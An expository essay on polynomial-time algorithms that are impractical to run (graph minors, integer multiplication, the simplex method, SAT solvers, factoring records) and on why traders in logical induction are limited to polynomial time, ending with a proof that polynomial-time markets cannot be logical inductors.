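The best-known polynomial algorithms that nobody can run have small exponents and enormous constant factors. One of them tests for graph minors.

A graph H is a minor of a graph G if one can get H from G by deleting vertices, deleting edges and contracting edges. Contracting an edge means merging its two endpoints into one vertex. Klaus Wagner proved in 1937 that one can draw a graph on a sheet of paper without crossings exactly when it has neither of two small graphs as a minor. The first has five vertices, each joined to all the others. The second has two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to every vertex in the other group.

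Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every class of graphs closed under taking minors has a finite list of forbidden minors. They also gave an algorithm that, for any fixed graph H, tests in time proportional to n^3 whether H is a minor of a graph with n vertices. Together these results give a polynomial-time test for membership in every such class, including the class of graphs that can be placed in three-dimensional space with no two loops linked.

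*Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time* (Korhonen, Pilipczuk and Stamoulis, 2024) explains how the algorithm works and presents a much faster version. The algorithm relies on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If the treewidth of G is large enough compared with H, then G contains an "irrelevant" vertex, whose deletion cannot change the answer. The algorithm repeatedly finds and deletes such a vertex until the treewidth falls below a bound that depends on H but not on n. The remaining graph can be split along small sets of vertices. The algorithm works through the pieces and records, for each such set, all the ways a copy of H might extend across it.

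The last stage produces much of the constant factor. The number of possibilities to record can grow exponentially or worse with the treewidth. If the bound on treewidth were 100 and the algorithm had to record 2^100 possibilities for each piece, it would need about 10^30 steps for each. Its running time would still be linear in n, because 2^100 is a constant. The bounds in the general theory are far larger than 100 even for small H, and nobody uses the general algorithm.

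Researchers have meanwhile lowered the exponent almost as far as it can go. Robertson and Seymour's algorithm takes about n^2 steps to find each irrelevant vertex and may have to find n of them, for a total of n^3. In 2012 Kawarabayashi, Kobayashi and Reed found a way to locate each one in about n steps, which lowers the total to n^2. Korhonen and colleagues still delete the vertices one at a time, but their data structure updates a decomposition of the graph with very little work after each deletion. Their algorithm takes n^(1+o(1)) steps, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. But this running time is for a fixed H, and the notation hides a factor that depends on H. They claim only that this factor is computable, and that claim relies on a new proof, not yet peer reviewed when they wrote, of one of Robertson and Seymour's theorems.

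For many classes of graphs, Robertson and Seymour's theorem guarantees that the list of forbidden minors is finite but gives no way to find it. A mathematician can therefore know that a polynomial-time test exists without being able to write one down. A model that allows its agents every polynomial-time strategy also allows them this test.

### Multiplying very long numbers

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in about n · log n · log log n steps, far fewer than the school method needs for long numbers. They conjectured that the best possible running time is proportional to n · log n. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021), in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, gave an algorithm with this running time.

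Their algorithm cuts the numbers into short pieces and arranges the pieces in an array with d dimensions. This turns one multiplication of n-bit numbers into many multiplications of numbers with roughly n^(1/d) bits, to which the algorithm applies the same procedure again. Let T(n) be the number of steps divided by n · log n. Harvey and van der Hoeven have to show that T(n) never exceeds some fixed number. They prove that

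T(n) < 1728/(d − 1/2) · T(n') + a constant,

where n' is the length of the shorter numbers. If the fraction is less than 1, the extra costs shrink from each round to the next and their sum stays bounded. If it is greater than 1, they may grow. The authors therefore choose d = 1729, which makes the fraction slightly less than 1.

An array with 1,729 dimensions takes a great many pieces to fill. The length of each side has to be a different prime number, a little below a power of two, and the proof that enough such primes exist works only for long sides. The algorithm therefore starts the recursion only when n is at least 2^(1729^12). The exponent 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38, so this value of n has about 2 × 10^38 decimal digits. For shorter inputs, which include every pair of numbers that could physically be written down, the algorithm uses any convenient existing method, such as the school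 method.

Harvey and van der Hoeven say they did not try to minimise the constants, and they outline changes that would allow d = 9. If the same threshold formula still applied, the new method would start at 2^(9^12) bits, a bit count with about 85 billion decimal digits. Further improvements would also gain little, because the new algorithm saves only a factor of log log n over Schönhage and Strassen's, which is already in wide use. With logarithms to base 2, that factor is 6 for numbers with 2^64 bits and only about 8 for numbers with 10^80 bits, roughly one bit for each atom in the observable universe. If the new algorithm's constant factor were ten times as large as Schönhage and Strassen's, it would still be slower at both sizes.

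Multiplication is feasible by older methods, so this example is consistent with the claim that every problem in P is feasible. But it shows that an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can be worse at every practical input size. The difference between a problem and an algorithm also matters for theories of agents, because a theorist who limits her agents to polynomial time is deciding which algorithms they may use.

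### The simplex method

The simplex method's exponential worst case comes from how it searches. The constraints of a linear program define a flat-sided region, and if a best solution exists, there is normally one at a corner. The method starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner that is at least as good, until it cannot improve further. Each move is called a pivot step, and when several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule chooses among them.

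In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty slightly tilted the sides of a cube in d dimensions, which has 2^d corners but can be described with 2d constraints. They showed that on the tilted cube, some pivot rules lead the simplex method through exponentially many corners before it reaches the best one. With 100 unknowns, the cube has only 200 constraints but about 10^30 corners.

*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, for almost every major pivot rule, researchers have found examples on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. The best proven worst-case bound for any simplex method still grows faster than any polynomial. In practice, the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. Linear programming software still includes the simplex method, even though polynomial-time alternatives have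 existed for decades.

Mathematicians in the 1970s and 1980s tried to explain this by proving that the method is fast on average over random linear programs. But the linear programs solved in practice are highly structured, so those results may not apply to them. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise. An adversary chooses a linear program, and then independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the constraints. The smoothed running time is the expected time on the altered program, maximized over the adversary's choices. It is close to the worst-case time when σ is near 0, and close to an average-case time when σ is large, because the noise then outweighs the adversary's choice.

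To explain why the simplex method is fast, Spielman and Teng proved that a version of it has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the random noise added to the program. The usual interpretation is that bad examples depend on precise details that a little noise destroys. But their first bound was of the order of σ^(−30) · d^55 · n^86 for d unknowns and n constraints. With 10 unknowns, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is about 10^227, before any constant factor. A region with 20 constraints in 10 dimensions has at most 184,756 corners, so the bound is useless at this size.

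Later work reduced the exponents, and Bach and Huiberts brought the main term down to σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) pivot steps, which is about 40,000 in the same example if we again leave out the constant. Like Spielman and Teng, they analyse a pivot rule that moves from an auxiliary objective, whose best corner is the starting point, to the objective the user wants to maximize. The path corresponds to the outline of the region's two-dimensional "shadow", so the number of pivot steps depends on how many corners the shadow has. They choose the auxiliary objective at random, whereas in earlier proofs it was fixed in advance and the noise had to rule out shadows with too many corners. Bach and Huiberts also prove that no simplex method can improve much on the factor σ^(−1/2), because on some noisy programs even the shortest path between two corners is nearly that long.

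Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that the noise in smoothed analysis doesn't resemble anything in real linear programs, which is a separate question from how sharp the bound is. In most practical programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraints are nonzero, but this noise makes all of them nonzero. If one adds noise only to the entries that were already nonzero, one standard pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee-Minty example, because the long path does not depend on the exact values of those entries.

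Smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise, whereas the manuals for commercial solvers tell users to enter their data as precisely as possible. The numbers in a real linear program are also not independent of each other. In one well-known example, independent random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a single constraint cause the original solution to violate it by 150% on average.

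Bach and colleagues try to do better by basing their assumptions on the software itself. They read the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, and interviewed developers. They found that solvers accept solutions that violate the constraints by small amounts, commonly around 10^(−6), and that every major solver deliberately adds small random changes of its own before or during the search. They then proved that a simplex method with these features takes an expected number of pivot steps that is, apart from a logarithmic factor, at most proportional to

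d · √(d · M · ln n / η).

Here M measures the width of the region, and η is the size of the solver's random changes. The constraints keep their zeros, and one can measure M on real examples.

This explanation is more convincing because the randomness comes from the solver, where it really occurs. But the formula is still far from accurate. For 1,000 unknowns, 2,000 constraints, a tolerance of 10^(−6) and a region about as wide as a cube with sides of length 1, it gives more than a billion pivot steps, while a solver would need a few thousand in practice. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen to keep the mathematics manageable. Even so, it supports the view that the simplex method behaves like a polynomial-time algorithm on the programs people actually meet.

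### Satisfiability solvers

Linear programming is in P, so anyone who doubted the simplex method could use a polynomial-time algorithm instead. No such algorithm is known for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning "true" or "false" to each of its variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, SAT problems arise when people check whether a set of specifications is consistent, for example in scheduling a conference or designing a circuit board. SAT is NP-complete, like Gödel's question about short proofs, so the Cobham-Edmonds thesis classes it as infeasible unless P = NP.

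Engineers nevertheless routinely use SAT solvers to check chip and software designs. Some of their formulas have more than a million variables, so trying every assignment would mean going through more than 2^1,000,000 cases.

Solvers usually work with formulas made of many clauses. Each clause is a list of conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one condition in every clause has to hold. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If a clause has only one condition that can still hold, that condition must hold, which fixes another variable and may fix many more. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver finds a combination of earlier values that caused it and adds a new clause to forbid that combination. It then undoes some of its assignments and continues. A single learned clause can rule out a huge number of assignments. This technique,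 called conflict-driven clause learning, dates from the 1990s. Modern solvers combine it with rules of thumb, such as guessing first the variables that were involved in recent contradictions.

The technique works well on formulas from engineering because they have a lot of structure. A circuit's parts have few connections between them, and the values of its inputs determine all the others. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure such structure, but none reliably predicts which formulas will be easy.

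Much smaller formulas can defeat the same solvers. One such formula states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two in the same hole. It has 420 variables, one for each pigeon-hole pair, and a person can see at once that it cannot be true. But a solver that relies only on guessing and clause learning in effect has to construct a proof in a simple logical system called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. No rule of thumb for choosing variables can get around this, although solvers that can count or recognise symmetries handle these formulas easily. Random formulas with three conditions per clause and about 4.27 clauses per variable can also be very hard, even with only a few hundred variables.

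The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver will succeed. A solver's successes do not make SAT feasible in the sense of the thesis, which requires one procedure that works for every formula. But an engineer only needs to know about her particular formula, and she can learn very little about it from the worst case over all formulas of the same length.

### Factoring records

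In the factoring game, Alice chooses her number so that Bob will fail to factor it, whereas people who write linear programs and design circuits are not trying to make them hard to solve. Despite this choice, Bob can factor surprisingly large numbers with a superpolynomial-time algorithm.

The RSA numbers are test cases for factoring algorithms. Each is the product of two large primes, like the numbers used in RSA encryption. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits (829 bits). According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), this took 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years.

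The record fell twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computation took about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over many machines, and that Lu put the cost at about $414,000. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then announced the factors of the 896-bit RSA-896, the largest RSA number publicly known to have been factored. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* gives the time as 10 days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 GPU-years. We cannot compare GPU-years directly with the core-years of the earlier record, because a GPU does far more work in a year than a processor core.

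All three computations used the same algorithm, the number field sieve, which is the fastest known for numbers of this size. The 2026 teams adapted existing software to run on GPUs with the help of AI programs, and Lu estimates that this cut the cost of the longest stage about tenfold.

Alice can respond by choosing a longer number. John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2,048-bit key, the minimum size experts now recommend, would take about 10^10 times as much work to factor as RSA-260. At that rate, Lu's method would need more than 100 billion GPU-years. If Alice multiplies her primes by the school method, producing the longer number takes only about 5.6 times as much work as producing an 862-bit number. She can therefore stay ahead of Bob with little extra work, even if his computers continue to improve.

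Growth rates are the right thing to study here because one player can choose the size of the problem. If the other player's work grows much faster with size than hers, she can always find a size at which she wins. Nobody chooses the size of an airline's scheduling problem to make it too hard to solve, so the worst-case growth rate matters much less to the airline.

A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would change Alice's position, but perhaps not immediately. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had found one. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that neither company had announced one. Aaronson, who had mentioned the rumours on his weblog, struck out his comment and asked readers not to treat it as confirmation. The article notes that even a proven polynomial-time algorithm might not break today's keys, depending on its constants and the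 computing resources it actually needs.

### How far the defenders' reply goes

Ladha and colleagues reply that impractical polynomial algorithms are rare and tend to improve, which fits some of these cases. They mention that exponents fall and that programmers reduce hidden constants, treat special cases separately and adapt algorithms to the hardware.

The reply is convincing about exponents, since even the bounds in smoothed analysis fell quickly once people worked on them. It is also good enough for multiplication, where the impractical algorithm is only a curiosity and practical ones exist.

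This argument works less well for graph minors. The exponent fell from 3 to 2 to almost 1, as Ladha and colleagues would predict, but the general algorithm remained unusable because the main obstacle was the constant factor. Some special cases have simpler algorithms, and researchers have worked on reducing the constant factor for planar graphs. Nobody has done this for the general problem, and it may be impossible.

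The reply does not apply to SAT or factoring, since nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for either that could be improved. The history of factoring suggests that superpolynomial algorithms also improve steadily. Programmers reduce their constants and adapt the software to new hardware, as they do for polynomial algorithms.

Defenders have a better answer to these cases, at least where the thesis is used to limit agents. Anyone who runs a slow procedure will stop it eventually. Suppose an agent runs the simplex method for at most n^5 steps and, if it has not finished, switches to a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. Her strategy always takes polynomial time, and on ordinary linear programs it does what the simplex method does. An engineer can likewise give her SAT solver a polynomial time limit and accept that it will sometimes return no answer. For any procedure that always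 finishes and any largest input size, some polynomial time limit is high enough that the procedure finishes within it on every input up to that size. Restricting agents to polynomial time therefore rules out very little that people could use.

By the same argument, the restriction implies little about any particular size. John D. Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about as much work as trying 2^107 encryption keys. Even if each key takes several thousand steps, the total is less than 2,048^11, which is 2^121. If Bob runs the number field sieve on n-bit numbers and gives up after n^11 steps, he is a polynomial-time player, and he can therefore factor every 2,048-bit number that Alice might choose. The restriction only prevents him from continuing to succeed as the numbers grow.

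Limiting agents to polynomial time does not exclude polynomial strategies that are too slow to run. To exclude those, a theorist would have to say how many steps an agent can take on inputs of a given size, and she adopted an asymptotic definition to avoid choosing such numbers.

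## Why traders in logical induction are limited to polynomial time

In logical induction, the agent is a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and her opponents are traders, which are betting strategies that try to win money from her. The polynomial-time limit applies to the traders, whereas in the factoring game it applies to the agent under study.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to defend the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks rain has a probability of 60% and no rain also has a probability of 60%. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and people whose probabilities obey the laws are safe from it.

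This argument sets too high a standard for someone who is uncertain about mathematics. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require the reasoner to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can win money from anyone who hasn't. To be safe from every bookmaker, she would have to be logically omniscient. The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) called for a weaker requirement. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed one, under which the reasoner only has to withstand betting strategies that a machine can produce in polynomial time.

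### The criterion

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at these prices on request. The sequence of prices is called a market, and some algorithm must be able to compute it.

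Meanwhile, a deductive process releases theorems. By day n it has released a finite set of sentences, D_n, and it never retracts any. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The theory uses "worlds" to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It may still contradict arithmetic in ways that take longer to discover. The digit of π is 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others until a proof settles it.

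A trader is a rule that gives an order for each day, stating how many shares of certain sentences to buy or sell. The number of shares can depend on that day's prices and on earlier ones, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. Without this condition, a trader could buy a share of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell a share at any other price. It would win at every price the reasoner could post. If the order varies continuously, the trader does nothing at some price between the buying range and the selling range.

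A trader is efficiently computable (e.c.) if a machine can write down its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula with the prices left as variables, and the time limit applies only to writing this formula.

Each day, we add up a trader's cash and shares and value the total in every plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by day 9 and could still lose all of it. From day 10 on, it cannot lose money, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead.

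A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, though it does prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases the statement that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

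A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market can lose any finite amount to such a trader and still meet this criterion. For example, it could post absurd prices for the first million days, provided its later prices were good enough.

### A trader that buys low and sells high

Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, forever. A trader can exploit this without knowing anything about the sentence, roughly by buying a share when the price is low and selling it when the price is high.

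To make the order continuous, we let the trader act gradually. If it holds H shares and today's price is x, it trades

(1 − H) · b(x) − H · s(x)

shares, where a negative number means a sale. The buying rate b(x) is 1 up to 40 cents, falls in a straight line to 0 at 45 cents, and stays there. The selling rate s(x) is 0 up to 55 cents, rises in a straight line to 1 at 60 cents, and stays there. The table follows the trader through one swing of the price.

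| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.42 | buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −$0.252 | $0.348 |
| 3 | $0.38 | buys 0.4 | 1 | −$0.404 | $0.596 |
| 4 | $0.50 | none | 1 | −$0.404 | $0.596 |
| 5 | $0.58 | sells 0.6 | 0.4 | −$0.056 | $0.344 |
| 6 | $0.64 | sells 0.4 | 0 | $0.200 | $0.200 |

At the end of the swing the trader holds no shares and has made 20 cents, whether or not the sentence is true. If the same prices recur every five days, it is $40 ahead after 200 swings. At other prices the profit may be smaller, but the trader always pays less than 45 cents a share and sells for more than 55, so it makes at least 10 cents on each full swing. It never holds more than one share, so it never risks more than 45 cents.

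Without the limit of one share, a trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then 1,000. It would make money every time, but there would be no limit on what it could lose while holding the shares, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

This trader is efficiently computable. Its holdings depend on every trade so far, so its formula for day n repeats the trading rule once for each earlier day, and a machine can write this formula out in polynomial time. A logical inductor's price for a sentence therefore cannot swing across this range forever. Traders with other thresholds rule out every other persistent swing in the same way, so each sentence's price must converge. Nobody has to know in advance which thresholds will matter, because the criterion covers all these traders.

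### A clock for every machine

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm, LIA, that computes one. LIA combines more and more traders and chooses prices at which the combination gains almost nothing. This requires a way to generate all the efficiently computable (e.c.) traders one after another.

No algorithm can always tell from a machine's program whether it runs in polynomial time, so we can't list the polynomial-time machines by listing all machines and removing the slow ones. A standard technique in complexity theory is to list all pairs of a machine and a polynomial instead, and use the polynomial as a time limit. On day n, each pair's trader runs the machine for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the machine finishes in time and outputs a valid order, the trader places that order. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day.

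A machine that needs exactly n^3 steps to write its order on day n trades only for the first 100 days if its clock is 100n^2, but every day if its clock is n^3. Every pair of machine and clock on the list is an e.c. trader, even if the machine would run forever without its clock. Every e.c. trader is also on the list, because some polynomial gives its machine enough time. Most appear infinitely often, which does no harm.

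Some limit of this kind is necessary because no algorithm can list all computable traders. Given such a list, one could define a new computable trader whose order on day n differs from that of the nth trader, so the new trader would not be on the list. But the clock doesn't have to be a polynomial. Clocks of the form 2^(n^k) would produce a list of exponential-time traders just as easily, and clocks of the form c · n would produce one of linear-time traders.

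### Why polynomials are convenient

The argument about price swings is typical of the proofs in this theory. To show that logical inductors have some property, one supposes that a market lacks it, describes a trader that would exploit the market because of this, and checks that the trader is efficiently computable. The class of traders must therefore include every trader that the proofs use, and some of these need considerably more computation than others.

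The traders that need the least computation appear in the proof of limit coherence, the theorem that the limits of the prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Every day, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ and buy one share of "φ or ψ". It receives 70 cents and pays 60, and the shares cancel out in every plausible world. The order is the same every day except for the date, so writing it on day n takes only O(log n) steps. The trader has to wait until the prices are close to their limits and the deductive process has ruled out that both sentences are true. There may be no way to tell when that will be, but it is some fixed day, so its number can be built into the trader.

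The trader used to prove non-dogmatism takes more work. Non-dogmatism is the theorem that the price of a sentence approaches zero only if the sentence is refutable. Suppose the price of an irrefutable sentence did approach zero. A trader could then buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total but eventually own arbitrarily many shares. The deductive process never rules out the worlds in which the sentence is true, so the trader's plausible worth would have no upper limit. Since prices can hover near a threshold, the trader may have to buy each share in fractions over many days and keep a separate record for each share. Garrabrant and colleagues say that writing all this down takes O(n^3 log n) steps. By my count of the terms in their definition, the records for day 1,000 refer to earlier purchases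 about 167 million times.

A third theorem, provability induction, concerns theorems that are easy to state but may be very hard to prove. If a program can write the sentence φ_n in time polynomial in n, and every φ_n is a theorem, then the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't release a proof until much later. The trader in this proof buys φ_n whenever it is too cheap, but has to avoid tying up too much money in open bets. Working out which bets the deductive process has settled may take a very long time, so the trader uses a rough check that takes O(n^2) steps. The check runs the slow procedure for each day up to n, but for no more than n steps each time. It may list a settled bet as open for a while, but it eventually lists the bet as settled.

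Provability induction also shows why a fixed exponent would be awkward. A trader must write down φ_n to bet on it. If this takes n^7 steps, a limit of n^5 excludes the trader, and a limit of n^7 may leave no time to check old bets. Polynomial time avoids this problem because two polynomial-time tasks done in sequence still take polynomial time.

Garrabrant and colleagues use polynomial time because it has "some closure properties that are convenient", and they describe the framework as "not wedded to this definition". They add that a limit of O(n^2) would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. None of the proofs depends on whether anyone could actually run the traders, and a trader that needs n^1000 steps counts like any other. They do motivate the criterion with what sounds like a claim about feasibility, that it should be impossible to make a Dutch book against a good reasoner "in practice".

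*Logical Induction* also considers limiting traders to linear time. It says that the method of aggregating traders would be the same, but that the resulting market would lack some of the desirable properties, which it does not list. The O(log n) traders would still be available, but the non-dogmatism trader would not. Even the trader that buys low and sells high would be slightly too slow as written, because it needs about n copies of its rule and each copy contains dates of up to log n digits. The theorems might still hold, since a faster trader might do the same job.

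If traders were limited to linear time, the clearest loss would be that the market might learn some patterns later. Suppose writing φ_n takes about n^2 steps by any method. No linear-time trader can then regularly bet on φ_n on day n, so the criterion doesn't constrain its price that day. By day n^2, a linear-time trader has enough time to write φ_n and bet on it, so the market would still have to learn the pattern eventually.

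### Polynomial in the number of the day

The definition of efficiently computable (e.c.) measures a trader's running time on day n against n itself, or equivalently against the length of n in unary notation, where 5 is written as 11111. This choice matters as much as the choice of polynomials. If the limit were polynomial in the number of digits of n, a trader with a cubic limit would get only 7^3 = 343 steps on day 1,000,000. The trader that buys low and sells high would not have time to write out its million copies of the rule. Of the traders described above, only the O(log n) ones would remain, and the proof that uses them assumes that prices converge, which the excluded trader was needed to show.

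The "input" is also unusual because it is a date. In the factoring game, n measures the size of Bob's task, whereas in logical induction n is the number of days the market has been open. A trader may bet on short or long sentences, but its time limit depends only on n. A trader limited to n^2 steps gets 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000.

The deductive process is indexed by the same days as the traders, and the theorist can choose how fast it releases theorems. Suppose that on day n it released all theorems with proofs of up to 2^n characters, instead of n. The definition of an e.c. trader would not change, but traders would have far less time for each theorem released.

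In the original definition, traders receive the day number n but not the theorems. This works when the deductive process is computable, because a trader can recompute some of its output, as the rough check for open bets does. It doesn't work if the process also reports coin tosses or sensor readings, which no trader could compute. A proposed amendment therefore gives the trader every sentence the process has released up to the previous day, and allows it time polynomial in n plus the total length of those sentences.

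The extra term can make a large difference. Suppose a sensor produces 2^n readings on day n, which is about a million on day 20. On day 21, a trader limited to n^3 steps can take only 9,261, too few to read even 1% of the readings from day 20. A higher exponent only delays the problem, because 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. Under the amendment, the trader always has time to read the data, but in this example "polynomial time" allows a number of steps exponential in n. Whether a trader counts as efficient then depends on how much the deductive process releases as well as on the trader's own program.

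### Exponential-time inductors inside polynomial-time ones

A theorem of Scott Garrabrant's gives a much more extreme example of this dependence on the calendar. Suppose we take any logical inductor in the usual sense and keep only its prices on days 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. We renumber these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so that day 6 of the new market is day 2^64 of the old one, and do the same with the deductive process. The result is an exponential-time inductor, meaning that it can't be exploited even by a trader that may take up to c · 2^(n^c) steps on day n, for any fixed c.

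Suppose that some exponential-time trader T exploits the new market. The proof uses T to build a polynomial-time trader S for the old market. On day m, S checks whether m equals 2^(2^n) for some n. If not, it does nothing. If so, it computes T's order for day n and places that order, replacing each reference to a price on day i of the new market with a reference to the price on day 2^(2^i) of the old one.

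We have to check that S runs in time polynomial in m. T takes at most c · 2^(n^c) steps, while m = 2^(2^n). Since 2^n grows faster than n^c, T takes fewer than m steps for all but finitely many n, and a large enough constant covers the exceptions. Rewriting the dates makes the formula longer, but each new date has at most about log2 m digits, so the total time is still polynomial in m. For example, if T takes 2^(n^3) steps, it needs 2^64 steps on day 4, when m is only 2^16. That is m^4, the highest power of m this trader ever needs. From n = 10 onwards, T takes fewer than m steps.

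S exploits the old market. On the days when S trades, it pays the same prices as T and the same worlds are plausible, so its worth is the same as T's and has no upper limit. Between those days its holdings don't change, and any theorems the deductive process releases can only eliminate worlds, so its worst possible loss cannot grow. S is therefore an e.c. trader that exploits a logical inductor, which is impossible, so T cannot exist.

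The gaps between days have to be this large because 2^(n^c) is not polynomial in 2^n when c is greater than 1. If we only wanted protection against traders that take 2^(cn) steps, days 2^n would be enough, since 2^(cn) is (2^n)^c. By the same argument, days 2^n of a linear-time inductor form a polynomial-time inductor, so the prices on those days converge, even if prices on other days do not.

The converse of Garrabrant's theorem is false. A market could use an exponential-time inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and alternate every price between $0 and $1 on the remaining days. The prices on the selected days would satisfy even the stronger criterion, but the full market would be easy to exploit.

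The theorem makes the distinction between polynomial and exponential traders look rather arbitrary. A single sequence of prices can satisfy both criteria, depending on which days we count, and the theory doesn't specify how long a day lasts. So we shouldn't read "efficiently computable" as a claim about what real traders could do in real time.

The choice of time limit still matters once the calendar is fixed. An exponential-time inductor has to learn patterns by day n that a polynomial-time inductor may not learn until day 2^(2^n). For n = 6, that is day 2^64, which would arrive after about 585 billion years even if each day lasted one second. Some limit is also needed under any calendar, because every computable market can be exploited by some computable trader that is slow enough.

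One advantage of polynomial time over other possible limits doesn't depend on the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. The closure result that Ladha and colleagues cite implies that a theorist who wants quadratic-time checks, like the one for open bets, and wants to combine them freely needs all of polynomial time and nothing more.

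## Why the reasoner must compute more than the strategies it resists

A trader that can work out a market's prices before the reasoner posts them can make money from her forever. If some algorithm computes the prices in polynomial time, an efficiently computable trader has enough time to run the same algorithm. So no polynomial-time market is a logical inductor. The proof below derives this from the definitions of Garrabrant and colleagues rather than quoting a theorem from their paper.

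### Betting on the reasoner's own prices

Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Because the market is an algorithm, a sentence of arithmetic can describe its output, and a technique of Gödel's lets the sentence refer to itself. χ_n is true if its price that day is 30 cents, and false if its price is 50 or 70 cents.

Suppose the market takes n^3 steps to compute this price. On day n, a trader runs the market's algorithm to compute the price. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys a share, which will be worth $1. If it is 50 cents or more, the trader sells a share, which will be worth nothing. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process has settled the bet.

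Until then, some plausible worlds still give χ_n the wrong truth value. If the trader bet every day, its open bets might accumulate, and its possible loss in those worlds would then grow without limit. It therefore waits for each bet to settle before placing another. It can lose at most 50 cents on the open bet, because it either paid less than 50 cents for a share or received at least 50 cents for one on which it may owe $1. After k settled bets, the trader is at least k × 50 cents ahead, minus at most 50 cents for the open bet.

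The trader can use the rough check from the proof of provability induction to find out whether a bet has settled. This works if the deductive process is computable and eventually settles every χ_n. A process that releases all the theorems of Peano arithmetic settles them, because computing a price is a finite calculation and Peano arithmetic proves the result of every finite calculation.

The process does not have to be fast. Suppose the trader can confirm a bet from day k only on day 2^k. It then bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. By day 65,536 it has settled four bets and made at least $2, and the next bet will settle on day 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Its profits still grow without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

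The continuity rule doesn't stop this trader. The rule excludes orders that jump as the price changes, but this trader's order for day n is either "buy one share" or "sell one share" whatever the price, and a constant order is continuous. The trader uses the price earlier, to decide which order to write, and only the time limit restricts that stage.

The same conclusion follows more quickly from provability induction. If prices could be computed in polynomial time, a program could compute the price of χ_n and write down whichever of χ_n and its negation is true, also in polynomial time. These sentences would form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so a logical inductor's prices for them would have to approach $1, and its prices for their negations zero. This is impossible, because χ_n is priced below 50 cents whenever it is true and at 50 cents or more whenever it is false.

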